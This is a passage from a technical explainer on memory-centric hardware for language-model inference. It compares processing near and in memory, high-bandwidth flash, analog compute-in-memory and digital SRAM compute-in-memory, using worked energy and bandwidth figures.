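Every HBM stack sits on a base die, which passes data between the DRAM above it and the GPU beside it. One form of PNM adds processors to this die. Ma and Patterson expect it to have the same bandwidth as ordinary HBM but use a half to a third of the power, because the data travels a shorter distance. The base die has also become a better place for processors. SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E, but for HBM4 it uses a logic process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, according to Kwon (2026), *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*. SK hynix says that computing in the base die could speed up inference by as much as 5.15 times. If Ma and Patterson are right that the bandwidth stays the same, most of that gain would have to come from something else, such as the GPU and the base die working at the same time.

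Custom 3D stacking puts the DRAM directly on top of the processor, with many more vertical connections. Wittig puts the energy needed to move one bit at about 12 picojoules for memory on the circuit board, 3.5 for HBM and 0.2 for a die bonded directly onto another. At those rates, moving the 18.5 GB that DeepSeek-V3 reads per token takes about 0.5 joules from HBM and 0.03 from a bonded stack, compared with 0.012 for the arithmetic.

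Qualcomm plans to sell a design called High Bandwidth Compute, which puts an accelerator under a stack of LPDDR memory. Qualcomm (2026) gives targets of 133 TB per second for each card, about six times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, and six times HBM's bandwidth per watt. Customers can't yet test the chip. The company calls the 133 TB "effective" bandwidth, and Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators* points out that it hasn't explained what the accelerator under the memory does. Earlier efforts by memory makers to compute near DRAM never became popular. Heat is one difficulty, since a stack has less surface to cool than the same dies side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly at low voltage, which slows decode only slightly because decode needs little arithmetic.

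PNM doesn't require stacking. SK hynix and the chip designer Marvell have built a memory module with 16 Arm processor cores in its controller, which take over the processing of users' caches from the GPU. *SK Hynix teams up with Marvell to unveil CXL memory module* (Herald Business, 2026) reports 5.5 times the throughput of a single GPU in a test with long conversations. The module can process up to 200 GB of data per second, much less than one HBM stack can deliver, so the gain probably comes from its 512 GB of capacity, which holds caches that would not fit on the GPU.

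### Why data centers and phones may choose differently

Ma and Patterson estimate that processors inside memory chips (PIM) provide 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, and processors next to the chips (PNM) provide 2 to 5 times. They still prefer PNM for data centers, mainly because it is easier to write software for. A PIM processor works on the data in its own memory bank, so programmers have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need one another's results. With PNM, the pieces can be 16 to 32 GB.

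DeepSeek-V3 is awkward to divide among small memory banks. At 4 bits per weight, it would fill between about 5,000 and 10,500 banks. Each expert takes up about 22 MB and would fit in a single bank, but a token uses only eight experts per layer, so eight banks would be active while thousands sat idle. Software can spread each expert over many banks, but each small multiplication then requires more broadcasting and collecting of data. Demand is also uneven. Jung, Min and Kim (2026) measured three test workloads in *NOVA* and found that each of the busiest tenth of experts handled about five times as many tokens as each of the others. They propose putting processors on dies bonded to the DRAM to run lightly used experts, and on the base die to run busy ones. In simulation, this design produced 4.5 times as much output as a GPU.

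PIM also has drawbacks in heat, density and price. A DRAM die can tolerate only a little extra power. The processors take up room that would otherwise hold memory cells, so UPMEM's modules store 25 to 50 percent as much as ordinary ones, and AiM and HBM-PIM store 75 percent. This is a serious loss when a model barely fits in ordinary memory. Ordinary DRAM is cheap because several companies make interchangeable chips in huge volumes, while a buyer of PIM may depend on one supplier for both memory and processor. Samsung is working with the standards body JEDEC on a common specification for the next generation, LPDDR6-PIM, which would help reduce that dependence.

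Manufacturers are looking for ways around the density problem. *SK하이닉스, '연산하는 메모리'로 AI 병목 푼다…"S램보다 용량 300배"* (Kwon, 2026) describes an SK hynix plan to make memory and logic on separate dies and bond them face to face. SK hynix still calls this PIM, but it is PNM by Ma and Patterson's definition, so the plan supports their view of where the technology should go.

Ma and Patterson acknowledge that phones are a different case. A phone serves one user, so there is no batch to share the weights, and it runs smaller models that are easier to divide. Energy also matters more. By Ma and Patterson's figures for LPDDR5, reading the 4 GB of weights in an 8-billion-weight model takes about 0.24 joules per token, so at 27 tokens per second the memory alone would draw more than 6 watts, a heavy load for a phone. Kim and colleagues estimate that a model with 34 billion 4-bit weights needs 170 GB per second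 of bandwidth to generate ten tokens per second, more than twice what a package of fast LPDDR5X can supply.

*Samsung bets on PIM while SK hynix keeps eye on HBM* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that Samsung is aiming LPDDR5X-PIM at phones and tablets. Phone software is not ready for it yet. *PIM-SHERPA* (2026) describes an experiment on Samsung's Galaxy S24+, where PIM weights would have to occupy one continuous region of memory that the processor does not cache. The phone had no such region large enough for a whole model, so the researchers emulated decode instead of timing it on the device.

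### The case for a system without GPUs

Gu and colleagues disagree that PIM is a poor fit for data centers. They found that GPUs running Llama 2 70B used only 21 percent of their computing capacity, so buyers pay for a lot of capacity they can't use. Batching conversations helps until their caches fill the GPUs' memory. On four A100s, throughput stopped improving at 128 conversations when each had 4,000 tokens, and at only eight when each had 32,000.

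Their proposed system, CENT, has no GPUs. It connects 32 devices through CXL, a standard link for attaching memory to computers. Each device contains 16 PIM chips modeled on AiM, which do the multiplications and additions that make up over 99 percent of the arithmetic. Near-memory units on the same device do the rest, so CENT also depends on PNM. Its designers answer the objection about capacity by connecting many devices. In simulation, CENT produced 2.3 times as many tokens as GPUs of similar average power, used 2.9 times less energy and gave 5.2 times as many tokens per dollar.

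These gains are small for the amount of bandwidth involved. With AiM's specifications, 32 devices would read about 500 TB per second, about sixty times as much as four A100s. The GPUs perform nearly as well because of batching. GPUs have also improved since the A100, and Rubin has eleven times its memory bandwidth. The case for processing in memory is strongest for long conversations, where caches keep batches small, but compressed caches like DeepSeek's weaken it there too. Gu and colleagues themselves suggest leaving prefill of long texts to GPUs.

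### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) adds capacity, whereas the designs above get more speed out of DRAM. Flash is the dense, permanent storage in phones and solid-state drives, and HBF stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson list an HBF stack at 512 GB, about ten times the capacity of an HBM4 stack, with the same read bandwidth of 1,638 GB per second. The figures come from projections by Sandisk, which first proposed the technology.

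A flash read takes microseconds, compared with at most about a tenth of a microsecond for DRAM, and returns a whole 4 KB page. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) compensates by reading many pages at once. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each die has 25 separately readable sections, called planes. A stack of sixteen dies then has 400 planes, and if each delivers a page every microsecond, the stack reaches 1.6 TB per second. Current fast flash is much slower, at 87 GB per second for sixteen dies of Samsung's Z-NAND and 262 GB per second for sixteen of Kioxia's XL-Flash.

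Model weights suit flash memory well. The processor reads them in a largely predictable order, so software can request the next pages before the processor needs them. *SlipStream* (2026) proposes arranging the weights with exactly one block of work per page, so that no bandwidth is wasted. The weights also rarely change, which matters because flash cells wear out after roughly 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites.

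The key-value cache is much less suitable because every token adds data to it. If the memory cells last for 100,000 rewrites and wear evenly, a 512 GB stack can accept about 540 MB of new data per second for three years. Llama 3.1 405B writes 516 KB per token, so the limit is about 1,050 tokens per second, counting prompt tokens. DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache raises the limit to about 7,700 tokens per second. Son and colleagues simulated three years of service with Llama 3 405B and Llama 4 Maverick and found that most workloads needed far more than 100,000 rewrites.

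HBF still looked attractive in the same simulations. Running either model took at least four GPUs with HBM4 but only one with HBF. In eight-GPU systems, HBF could serve 1.3 to 5.3 times as many users per GPU as HBM4 while giving each user at least ten tokens per second. These advantages depended on HBF reaching its projected bandwidth. At simulated speeds closer to those of existing flash, batches were often smaller than with HBM4, and up to 95 percent of the extra capacity went unused.

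Estimates of how much heat HBF produces also differ widely. Ma and Patterson expect less than 80 watts per stack, twice the figure for HBM4. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) cites an assumption of about 160 watts per stack. At that level, six stacks would draw nearly a kilowatt, possibly more than the GPU itself. Heat makes flash wear out faster.

For a person running a large model alone, HBF would avoid most of these problems. One stack could hold all of DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits and decode at most about 88 tokens per second, compared with 16 for the six DDR5 modules in the earlier example. At that speed the model adds about 6 MB per second to the cache, around 1 percent of what the stack can absorb, so the cache could also go in flash if the software collected the small additions into full pages. *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer built around HBF for models with a trillion weights. Nobody yet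 knows whether such a machine would be affordable, and *Beyond Capacity* (2026), which compares ways to add memory, lists HBF's cost as "not reported."

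## Analog compute-in-memory

Processing-in-memory shortens the path from the weights to the multipliers, but every bank still reads its weights out of the memory cells and passes them to a small processor. Analog compute-in-memory removes that step by multiplying inside the cells that store the weights, using the electric current that passes through them. Decode then has no weights to fetch, and memory bandwidth limits only the reading of the key-value cache. But the results are approximate, and converting between analog and digital signals uses up much of the energy and chip area that the arrays save.

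### One read, one matrix multiplication

An analog array is a grid of memory cells with wires along its rows and columns. Before the model runs, a programming circuit sets each cell's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, in proportion to one weight. To multiply, the chip applies a voltage to each row in proportion to one input number. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the cells' currents add up along each column wire, so the total represents the sum of each input times its weight, which is one number of the answer. All the columns work at once, so a single read multiplies the whole weight matrix by the input.

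A 2 × 2 array can illustrate the arithmetic. In this example, a conductance of 100 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts represents an input of 1. Conductances of a few hundred µS are realistic, since the cells described in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* range from 2.55 to 650 µS.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: input 2, or 0.2 V | weight 3, or 300 µS: 60 µA | weight 2, or 200 µS: 40 µA |
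| Row 2: input 1, or 0.1 V | weight 1, or 100 µS: 10 µA | weight 4, or 400 µS: 40 µA |
| Total current | 70 µA | 80 µA |

An output of 1 corresponds to 0.1 V × 100 µS, or 10 microamperes (µA), so the two totals represent 7 and 8. Ordinary multiplication gives the same results, since 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8.

Conductance can't be negative, so designers commonly give each weight two cells, one in a "plus" column and one in a "minus" column, and subtract the minus column's current from the plus column's. To change the weight of 1 to −1, the chip would move its 100 µS to the minus column. The plus column would then carry 60 µA and the minus column 10 µA, and the difference of 50 µA would represent 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.

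Real arrays are much larger. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron whose arrays each multiply 512 inputs by a 512 × 256 matrix in 360 nanoseconds. Four arrays in parallel use about 524,000 weights in that time. To keep up, a digital processor would need to fetch 4-bit weights at about 730 GB per second, nearly half the bandwidth of an HBM4 stack.

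### The converters

The rest of the processor works with digital numbers, so each array needs digital-to-analog converters (DACs) to turn the inputs into voltages or pulses, and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) to measure the column currents. The ADCs take the most space and energy. A column of 512 cells with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs can produce about two million different sums, which would take 21 bits to record exactly. An ADC's size and energy use rise steeply with each extra bit, so designers accept some rounding and use roughly 4 to 8 bits.

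On the IBM and Micron chip, each ADC lets the column current fill a capacitor, empties it, and counts how many times this happens. The chip sends each 8-bit input as a series of slices, starting with the most significant bits. It makes each slice count for less than the one before by shortening the pulse, lowering the voltage, or adding less to the count for each fill. Any charge left in the capacitor at the end of a slice would normally go uncounted. Carrying it over to the next slice markedly reduced the measured error, while rounding up between slices hardly helped.

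In resistive-memory designs, the ADCs can account for up to 88 percent of the energy of a read. They also take up space. On the IBM and Micron chip, the flash cells occupy about 0.25 square millimeters, while the converters, input drivers, working memory and control circuits that serve them occupy 5 square millimeters. Narayanan and colleagues expect a later version to need much less space, because the test chip includes extra circuits for calibration and experiments.

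A longer column does more multiplications per conversion, 512 in a 512-row column compared with 64 in a 64-row column. But it also produces a wider range of sums, which the same ADC rounds more coarsely, and larger currents, which lose more voltage along the wires. Cells can also share converters if they are stacked in layers, or tiers, and used one tier at a time, as in the IBM and Micron chip. Stacking lets the chip hold more weights but doesn't increase the number it can multiply at once.

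### Which cells to use

Resistive memory (also called RRAM or memristors) stores a value in a thin oxide layer between two electrodes, where a programming pulse grows or shrinks a conductive filament. Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a glassy state, which conducts poorly, and a crystalline state, which conducts well. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* explains how arrays of either kind store weights as pairs of cells. A flash cell is a transistor that traps electric charge, and the amount of charge sets how well it conducts. All three types of memory keep their contents without power.

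The number of reliable levels per cell varies widely. TetraMem, a California start-up that makes resistive memory, cites a 2023 result in which its cells held 2,048 distinguishable levels, or 11 bits. *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* uses about 255 levels, and Narayanan and colleagues aimed for 16. When TetraMem and SK hynix tested a chip on an image network, they programmed its cells to only about 2 bits, or roughly four levels (Shilov, 2026, *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*). A laboratory can spend a long time adjusting a single cell, but setting millions of cells that finely and keeping them there is much harder.

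EnCharge AI, which grew out of research at Princeton University, avoids the problem by using capacitors. An ordinary SRAM cell holds one bit of a weight and multiplies it by one bit of the input. If the result is 1, the cell charges a small metal capacitor. The chip then connects all the capacitors in a column, and their charge evens out to a voltage proportional to the number of ones. With a 1-volt supply, four cells with results of 1, 0, 1 and 1 would settle at 0.75 volts. The capacitance depends on the size and spacing of metal wires, which factories control closely, so these arrays have much less noise and drift. The chip can also rewrite SRAM quickly without wearing it out.

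SRAM takes up a lot of space. A 4-bit weight needs four cells of at least six transistors each, so a chip has room for only a small part of a large model and must keep loading the rest from DRAM. When EnCharge announced its EN100 accelerator in 2025, it specified more than 200 trillion operations per second in a laptop module using about 8 watts, and up to 272 GB per second of memory bandwidth across the product line. These figures are not independent measurements. At 272 GB per second, a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights can decode at most 68 tokens per second for one user, and the same limit applies to any processor with that bandwidth. The capacitors save energy on arithmetic, which helps with prefill, but they don't raise the memory limit on decode.

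### Noise, drift and how to live with them

A cell's conductance never quite matches its intended value. Programming leaves an error, each read adds random noise, and the conductance drifts over time. Drift is especially troublesome in phase-change memory. If the conductance of the 300 µS cell in the 2 × 2 example fell to 270 µS, column 1 would carry 64 µA instead of 70 µA, and an ADC that rounded to whole numbers would output 6 instead of 7.

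On the IBM and Micron chip, the measured error had a standard deviation of 4.1 percent of the largest output. Across the 48 tiers tested, the chip was more accurate than an exact digital multiplication with 3-bit weights but less accurate than one with 4-bit weights. Quantized language models often work well with 4-bit weights. But quantization software rounds each weight in a way meant to preserve the model's accuracy, while analog errors are random and change from one read to the next.

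Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated running an existing model unchanged on an analog chip. With resistive memory and 6-bit ADCs, Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, averaged 27.0 percent on four multiple-choice tests one day after the chip was programmed, which is close to guessing. It averages 74.4 percent on an ordinary computer.

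The usual remedy is to train the model further with simulated analog errors so that it learns to tolerate them. This works, but someone has to pay for the training and supply suitable data. IBM's Analog Foundation Models (2025) took billions of tokens of training. Anyone who wanted to move a new open-weight model to analog chips would have to repeat the process.

Without retraining the model's weights, Karfakis and Gupta change the numbers that the arrays process in a way that digital circuits can exactly undo. Part of each input is nearly constant from one token to the next, so they subtract the average input to keep it out of the noisy array, then add its precomputed contribution back at the end. In Qwen3-1.7B, this average accounts for between a quarter and a third of the input's total squared size.

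They also rotate the outputs. Most arrays use one ADC range for all their columns, so if one output is large, the chip must either clip it or measure the others coarsely. If four columns should produce 8, 0, 0 and 0, the software can mix them before programming the weights so that they produce 4, 4, 4 and −4. The largest value is half as big, so the ADC can use steps half as wide. The chip then reverses the mixing, using only additions, subtractions and shifts, to recover the original values.

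A similar rotation of the inputs spreads out the weights. The largest weight in an array has to fit within the highest conductance, so a few very large weights squeeze the rest into the bottom of the range, where noise matters most. Together, the two rotations cut the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one by a factor of 2.9 in Qwen3-1.7B. The input rotation has to stay inside each array, because otherwise a single large input would spread into all the arrays and widen every ADC's range.

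These changes raised Phi-4 from 27.0 to 72.2 percent, within 2.2 points of its normal score, and increased the number of operations by less than 1 percent. Smaller models recovered less. Under the conditions IBM used for its retrained models, Llama-3.2-1B reached 42.8 percent, compared with 36.4 percent without the changes and 45.5 percent after IBM's retraining. The larger Phi-3-mini came within 1.3 points of its retrained version. Drift remains a problem for some models. Over five days without reprogramming, the vision models lost at most 1.7 points, but Qwen3-1.7B lost more.

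These results are all simulated, at a scale far beyond existing hardware. At 512 × 512 cells per array, Phi-4 would need more than 53,000 arrays, while one of IBM's best-known analog chips has 34. Multiple-choice tests are also less sensitive to errors, because the model only has to rank a few answers. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has many more chances for an error to lead to a wrong answer, and Karfakis and Gupta did not test this.

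Designers can also keep the calculations most sensitive to errors off analog cells. *A mixed-precision memristor and SRAM compute-in-memory AI processor* describes a chip that divides a network among memristor arrays, SRAM arrays and small digital units based on each part's sensitivity to errors. The chip reached 28.6 trillion floating-point operations per second per watt on MobileNet-v2, a small image network. This approach is practical, but moving calculations to digital circuits gives up some of the advantage of analog ones.

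### Why attention is hard for these arrays

Weights suit analog arrays because they stay the same. The multiplications in attention involve the cached keys and values and a vector for the new token, called the query, all of which change as the conversation goes on. To do these multiplications in an array, the chip must first write the keys and values into its cells, which is what many analog cells do worst. To program the IBM and Micron chip, for example, the researchers erase a whole block of flash and then adjust its cells one by one.

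Wear makes this worse. Suppose an array stores the most recent 8,192 tokens of a conversation and the model continuously writes 50 tokens per second. The chip would overwrite each row about every 164 seconds, or about 190,000 times a year, so flash cells that survive 100,000 rewrites would last about six months.

Designers usually handle attention digitally, as Karfakis and Gupta assume, which limits what analog arrays can contribute to long conversations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 query heads of 128 numbers each, so every earlier token adds about 262,000 multiplications to producing a new one. The weights require 8 billion multiplications per token, however long the conversation. At 8,000 tokens, attention is therefore about a fifth of the total, and at about 30,000 tokens it equals the multiplications by weights. Analog arrays could then take over only half the arithmetic. The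 processor also still has to read the cache, which at 30,000 tokens and 16 bits per number takes up 4 GB, as much as the model's weights at 4 bits.

In *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried storing most of the cache in analog arrays anyway. They fitted a noise model to measurements of hundreds of analog chips and used it to simulate nine language models. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 11 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Noise in the cache raised average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91. Perplexity rose most in small models. Qwen3 0.6B went from 12.35 to 80.98, while OLMo 7B barely changed, from 16.11 to 17.33.

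Some tokens matter far more than others. Language models tend to pay a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, apparently because attention has to add up to 100 percent even when nothing is relevant. Noise in that token's key therefore disturbs every later token. Recent tokens also matter because they carry the local context. Feng and colleagues keep digital copies of the first eight tokens and the latest 120, and leave the rest to the analog arrays. This protected under 2 percent of an 8,000-token cache and lowered the average perplexity to 11.95.

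Older tokens move to the analog arrays in batches. The arrays write many rows at a time, so moving one token at a time would leave most of each write empty. Batching raised the share of rows in use from 23 to 91 percent. The chip keeps the digital copies until it has checked the analog ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 42.7 to 80.2 percent at a simulated chip temperature of 100°C. Protection increased decode energy by 3 percent and decode time by 4 percent. Those increases are relative to an unprotected analog chip, so we can't tell from them whether analog attention would use less energy than digital attention. Feng and colleagues list the energy and time figures as design estimates, and no one has run these models on the real chip. The method also doesn't address wear, since the arrays still have to store nearly every token of every conversation.

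### What measured chips have achieved

Efficiency figures for AI chips are usually given in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. The measured results below come from a comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, which assumes 8-bit inputs for every chip so that the results are comparable. The efficiency column covers the arrays and their converters but not everything else a complete product would need.

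| Chip | Cells | Weights held | TOPS/W | Cells' share of the area | Accuracy lost on the test network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, 2022 | NOR flash | 76 million | 5.2 | about 50% | not given (detecting human poses) |
| IBM, 2023 | phase-change | 8.5 million | 20 | about 48% | 0.9% (speech recognition) |
| IBM, 2023 | phase-change | 4 million | 9.8 | about 84% | 0.86% (CIFAR-10 images) |
| Research chip, 2025 | resistive | 64,000 | 20.7 | about 7% | 1.6% (handwritten digits) |
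| IBM and Micron, 2026 | 3D NAND flash | 24 million | 4.2 | about 5% | 0.43% (CIFAR-10 images) |

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports that IBM ran a speech model with 45 million weights on five of its 34-array chips, using more than 140 million phase-change cells. The chips had no digital processors or SRAM of their own, so other equipment did the supporting calculations. IBM researchers have since run ALBERT, a small transformer from 2019, on analog hardware. Both models are tiny by current standards.

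The flash chip matters because it packs 4.8 million weights into each square millimeter, more than ten times as many as the Mythic chip and over fifty times as many as IBM's phase-change chips. To build it, IBM and Micron bonded a logic die made on a 14-nanometer process to a wafer of flash memory. The chip ran the weight layers of an image network with 11 million weights, and software did the remaining operations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of picture, was 95.96 percent, compared with 96.39 percent in software. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, where accuracy fell from 79.8 to 76.57 percent. At this density, a model with 8 billion weights would take nearly 1,700 square millimeters, or about two chips of the largest size a factory can make. DeepSeek-V3 would cover about two 300-millimeter wafers.

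Because the chip reads its weights in place, it can go through all of them in about 17 microseconds, or 58,000 times per second. An HBM4 stack can be read in full 34 times per second, though it holds thousands of times as much data. In a machine built from hundreds of these analog chips, digital processing and the links between chips would limit speed long before the arrays did.

At 4.2 TOPS/W, the analog chip uses 0.24 picojoules per operation, more than the 0.16 that Dayo and colleagues assume for digital arithmetic on a data-center chip. Any saving must therefore come from not fetching the weights, and it shrinks as more users share each fetch. For a phone running an 8-billion-weight model for one person, the analog multiplications would take about 0.004 joules per token, a sixtieth of the 0.24 joules needed just to read the weights from LPDDR5. For a data center running DeepSeek-V3 with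 1,024 users in a batch, reading the weights from HBM4 and doing the digital arithmetic takes about 0.020 joules per token, compared with 0.018 for the analog chip. Attention would add to both data-center figures.

A 20 TOPS/W chip would use less energy, about 0.004 joules. But a mixture-of-experts model would leave most of the arrays idle at any moment, and the owner would still have to buy them all. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models that fit on the analog chip. Gains that large are plausible when a chip serves one user at a time, but not when a provider runs large batches.

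TetraMem's chips are the closest to products, but they are designed for small devices. *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design for Hyperdimensional Computing Based on Memristive System-on-Chip* (2025) describes the company's MX100 evaluation chip, which has ten cores and a small conventional processor that moves data between them. Each core has its own converters and a 248 × 256 grid of cells, so the chip has about 635,000 cells.

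In July 2026, TetraMem and SK hynix announced an analog chip for depthwise convolution, an operation common in image networks for phones. Depthwise convolution uses many small separate filters, which leave most of an analog array empty. Shilov reports that the chip, built on an old 65-nanometer process, performs 21.3 trillion operations per second per watt. Its often-quoted speed of 2.54 trillion operations per second is a theoretical peak, and the demonstration, on the small image network MobileNet, used only six of the ten compute units. Even the peak is less than a hundredth of the A100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic.

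TetraMem's next generation of chips uses a 22-nanometer process. *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge*, from the chip-design software supplier Synopsys, describes one chip, which has 4 MB of resistive memory, as "not designed to run large language models." The MLX200, made on the same process, is aimed at voice processing, wearable devices and always-on sensors, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026).

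In October 2026, TetraMem finished the design of the MLX300 and sent it for manufacture at 12 nanometers. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, gives its design goals as a capacity of up to 64 million 4-bit weights and an efficiency of more than 50 to 80 TOPS/W, two to four times that of the 65-nanometer chip. According to RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*, the chip needs no external DRAM for its weights, and its intended uses include small language models. But 64 million weights is only about half as many as in the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. A model with 8 billion weights would need 125 of these chips, and DeepSeek-V3 more than 10,000.

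Connecting 125 chips should be manageable, at least for one user. If each layer of the model occupied about four chips, the chips would pass only a few kilobytes per token from one layer to the next. Storing the key-value cache is harder. For an 8,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits, some thirty times one MLX300's capacity for weights, so the machine would also need ordinary memory.

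### Computing inside a flash drive

Flash stores far more than any of these chips, so several groups have proposed doing the arithmetic inside a solid-state drive. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, model one such machine in detail. The drive's flash array holds the weights and multiplies by them in place, its controller does the remaining arithmetic in whole numbers, and an ordinary PCIe connection links the drive to the computer.

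The design also avoids writing to flash during a conversation, because the heavy multiplication in attention uses only data that never changes. It represents each cached key or value as a combination of 16 vectors chosen from a dictionary of 32,768. The dictionary is stored permanently in flash, and the machine saves only the chosen vectors' indices and weights. To compare a query with the cache, the flash array multiplies the query by the whole dictionary once, and the controller assembles the results for each token from those products.

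To reduce reading further, the machine first approximates every key with only three dictionary vectors, picks the most relevant tenth of the tokens, and uses all 16 vectors for those. It keeps the latest 128 tokens exactly. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.65 with this method and whole-number arithmetic, compared with 44.07 normally, while the machine read about 15 times less cache data per token. These scores include the losses from compression and rounding, but an analog flash array would add noise of the kind IBM and Micron measured. The design also calls for 8-bit weights, roughly twice the precision the IBM and Micron cells achieved.

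The speed figures come from a mathematical model, not measurements of a built machine. For a single user of Llama 3.1 8B, the preferred version of the design takes 60 milliseconds per token with 1,000 tokens of context, compared with 184 for a neural processor with DDR5 memory. With 256,000 tokens of context, it takes 144 milliseconds, compared with 632.

Both comparisons overstate the flash design's advantage. The DDR5 machine reads 16-bit weights, although most people running a model at home would use 4-bit ones. Reading a quarter as much data would cut its time for short conversations to about 46 milliseconds, faster than the flash design. For long conversations, adding the dictionary method to the DDR5 machine cuts its time from 632 to 217 milliseconds, so most of the improvement comes from compressing the cache. Computing in flash makes it a further 1.5 times faster.

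The energy figures are harder to accept. Zhao, Kim and colleagues estimate that the DDR5 machine uses 102 joules per token for short conversations and the flash design uses 38. At the rate given by Ma and Patterson, reading 16 GB from DDR5 takes less than 4 joules. Other assumptions in the model must therefore account for most of the 102 joules, and the claimed 2.7-fold energy saving depends on them.

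## Digital compute-in-memory and models held in on-chip memory

Analog arrays give approximate results because they measure electric currents. Digital compute-in-memory also multiplies among the memory cells, but it uses ordinary logic gates, so the results are exact and the array needs no analog converters. The cells are SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip. They take up a lot of space, as in EnCharge's arrays, and the added logic takes up more, so few weights fit on a chip. Designers can either keep reloading the arrays from DRAM, in which case memory again limits decode, or spread the whole model over the SRAM of many chips.

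### How a digital array multiplies

TSMC presented a typical design in 2021. According to SemiWiki, each slice of the array holds 256 4-bit weights in standard SRAM cells, with a small logic gate attached to every cell. The gate multiplies the stored bit by one bit of the input, which a single gate can do because the product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1. An adder tree beside the cells then adds the 256 products in pairs, adds those sums in pairs, and continues until one total remains after eight levels.

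The chip feeds in each input one bit per clock cycle. If the highest bits go first, an accumulator doubles its running total before adding each new sum. The first column of the earlier 2 × 2 example had inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and 1. In binary, the inputs are 10 and 01. In the first cycle the array receives the bits 1 and 0, and the tree outputs 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. In the second cycle the array receives 0 and 1, and the tree outputs 1. The accumulator doubles the 3 to 6 and adds the 1 to get 7. An analog column gets the same answer only if its current is close enough to 70 µA.

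### The cost in area and power

The adders and their wiring take up space that could hold weights. In a conventional array of 16 rows and 8 columns, 128 wires carry the products to the adder tree, according to *SRAM Based Digital Custom Compute Engine for Improved Area Efficiency* (2026). The paper's design puts the first level of adders among the cells, which reduces the number of wires to 72 and leaves three levels in the tree instead of four.

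Even on advanced processes, these arrays hold few weights. Fujiwara, Mori and colleagues (2024) describe a 3-nanometer TSMC array that stores just under a million 4-bit weights per square millimeter, about a fifth of the density of IBM and Micron's analog flash chip. At that density, a model with 8 billion weights would fill about ten of the largest chips a factory can make, and DeepSeek-V3 would fill about ten wafers.

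Digital arrays also use more power than analog ones. In the simulated 7-nanometer chip in *PRIMAL* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the digital array has a quarter as many cells as the analog one and takes up a quarter of the area, but it draws eight times the power.

Digital arrays improve with each new manufacturing process. Gul, Shams and Al-Khalili (2023), in *FinFET 6T-SRAM All-Digital Compute-in-Memory for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, point out that SRAM consists only of transistors, while most competing memories need special materials that keep them on older processes. TSMC's 2021 array, made at 22 nanometers, reached 89 TOPS/W and 16.3 TOPS per square millimeter. Its 2-nanometer successor reaches up to 234.4 TOPS/W and 511.9 TOPS per square millimeter, according to the VLSI Symposium (2026). These are peak figures for a single array, and comparisons between them are rough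 because efficiency depends on the number format, how many weight bits are ones, and how often the input bits change.

### From one array to a whole machine

The savings look much smaller when the weights still come from DRAM. In a simulation in *Leveraging Compute-in-Memory for Efficient Generative Model Inference in TPUs* (2025), replacing the matrix units of a Google TPU with digital arrays cut those units' energy use by a factor of up to 27.3. But for one user of DeepSeek-V3 on HBM4, reading the weights takes nearly 40 times as much energy as the arithmetic, so the same improvement would save less than 3 percent of the two combined. With 1,024 users in a batch, it would save more than half, because batching greatly reduces the energy each user needs for reading the weights. Digital arrays fed from DRAM therefore save a larger share of the energy for a large provider than for a person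 running a model alone.

*EdgeCIM* (Bazzi, Rakka and colleagues, 2026) simulated a complete accelerator for laptops and phones running models of up to 4 billion weights. The weights stay in ordinary low-power DRAM, and the chip loads them into its arrays a block at a time, between 1,680 and 20,304 times per token. To avoid waiting for each block, some arrays compute while others load the next one. With 4-bit weights, this made decode 1.71 times faster on average than using all the arrays at once.

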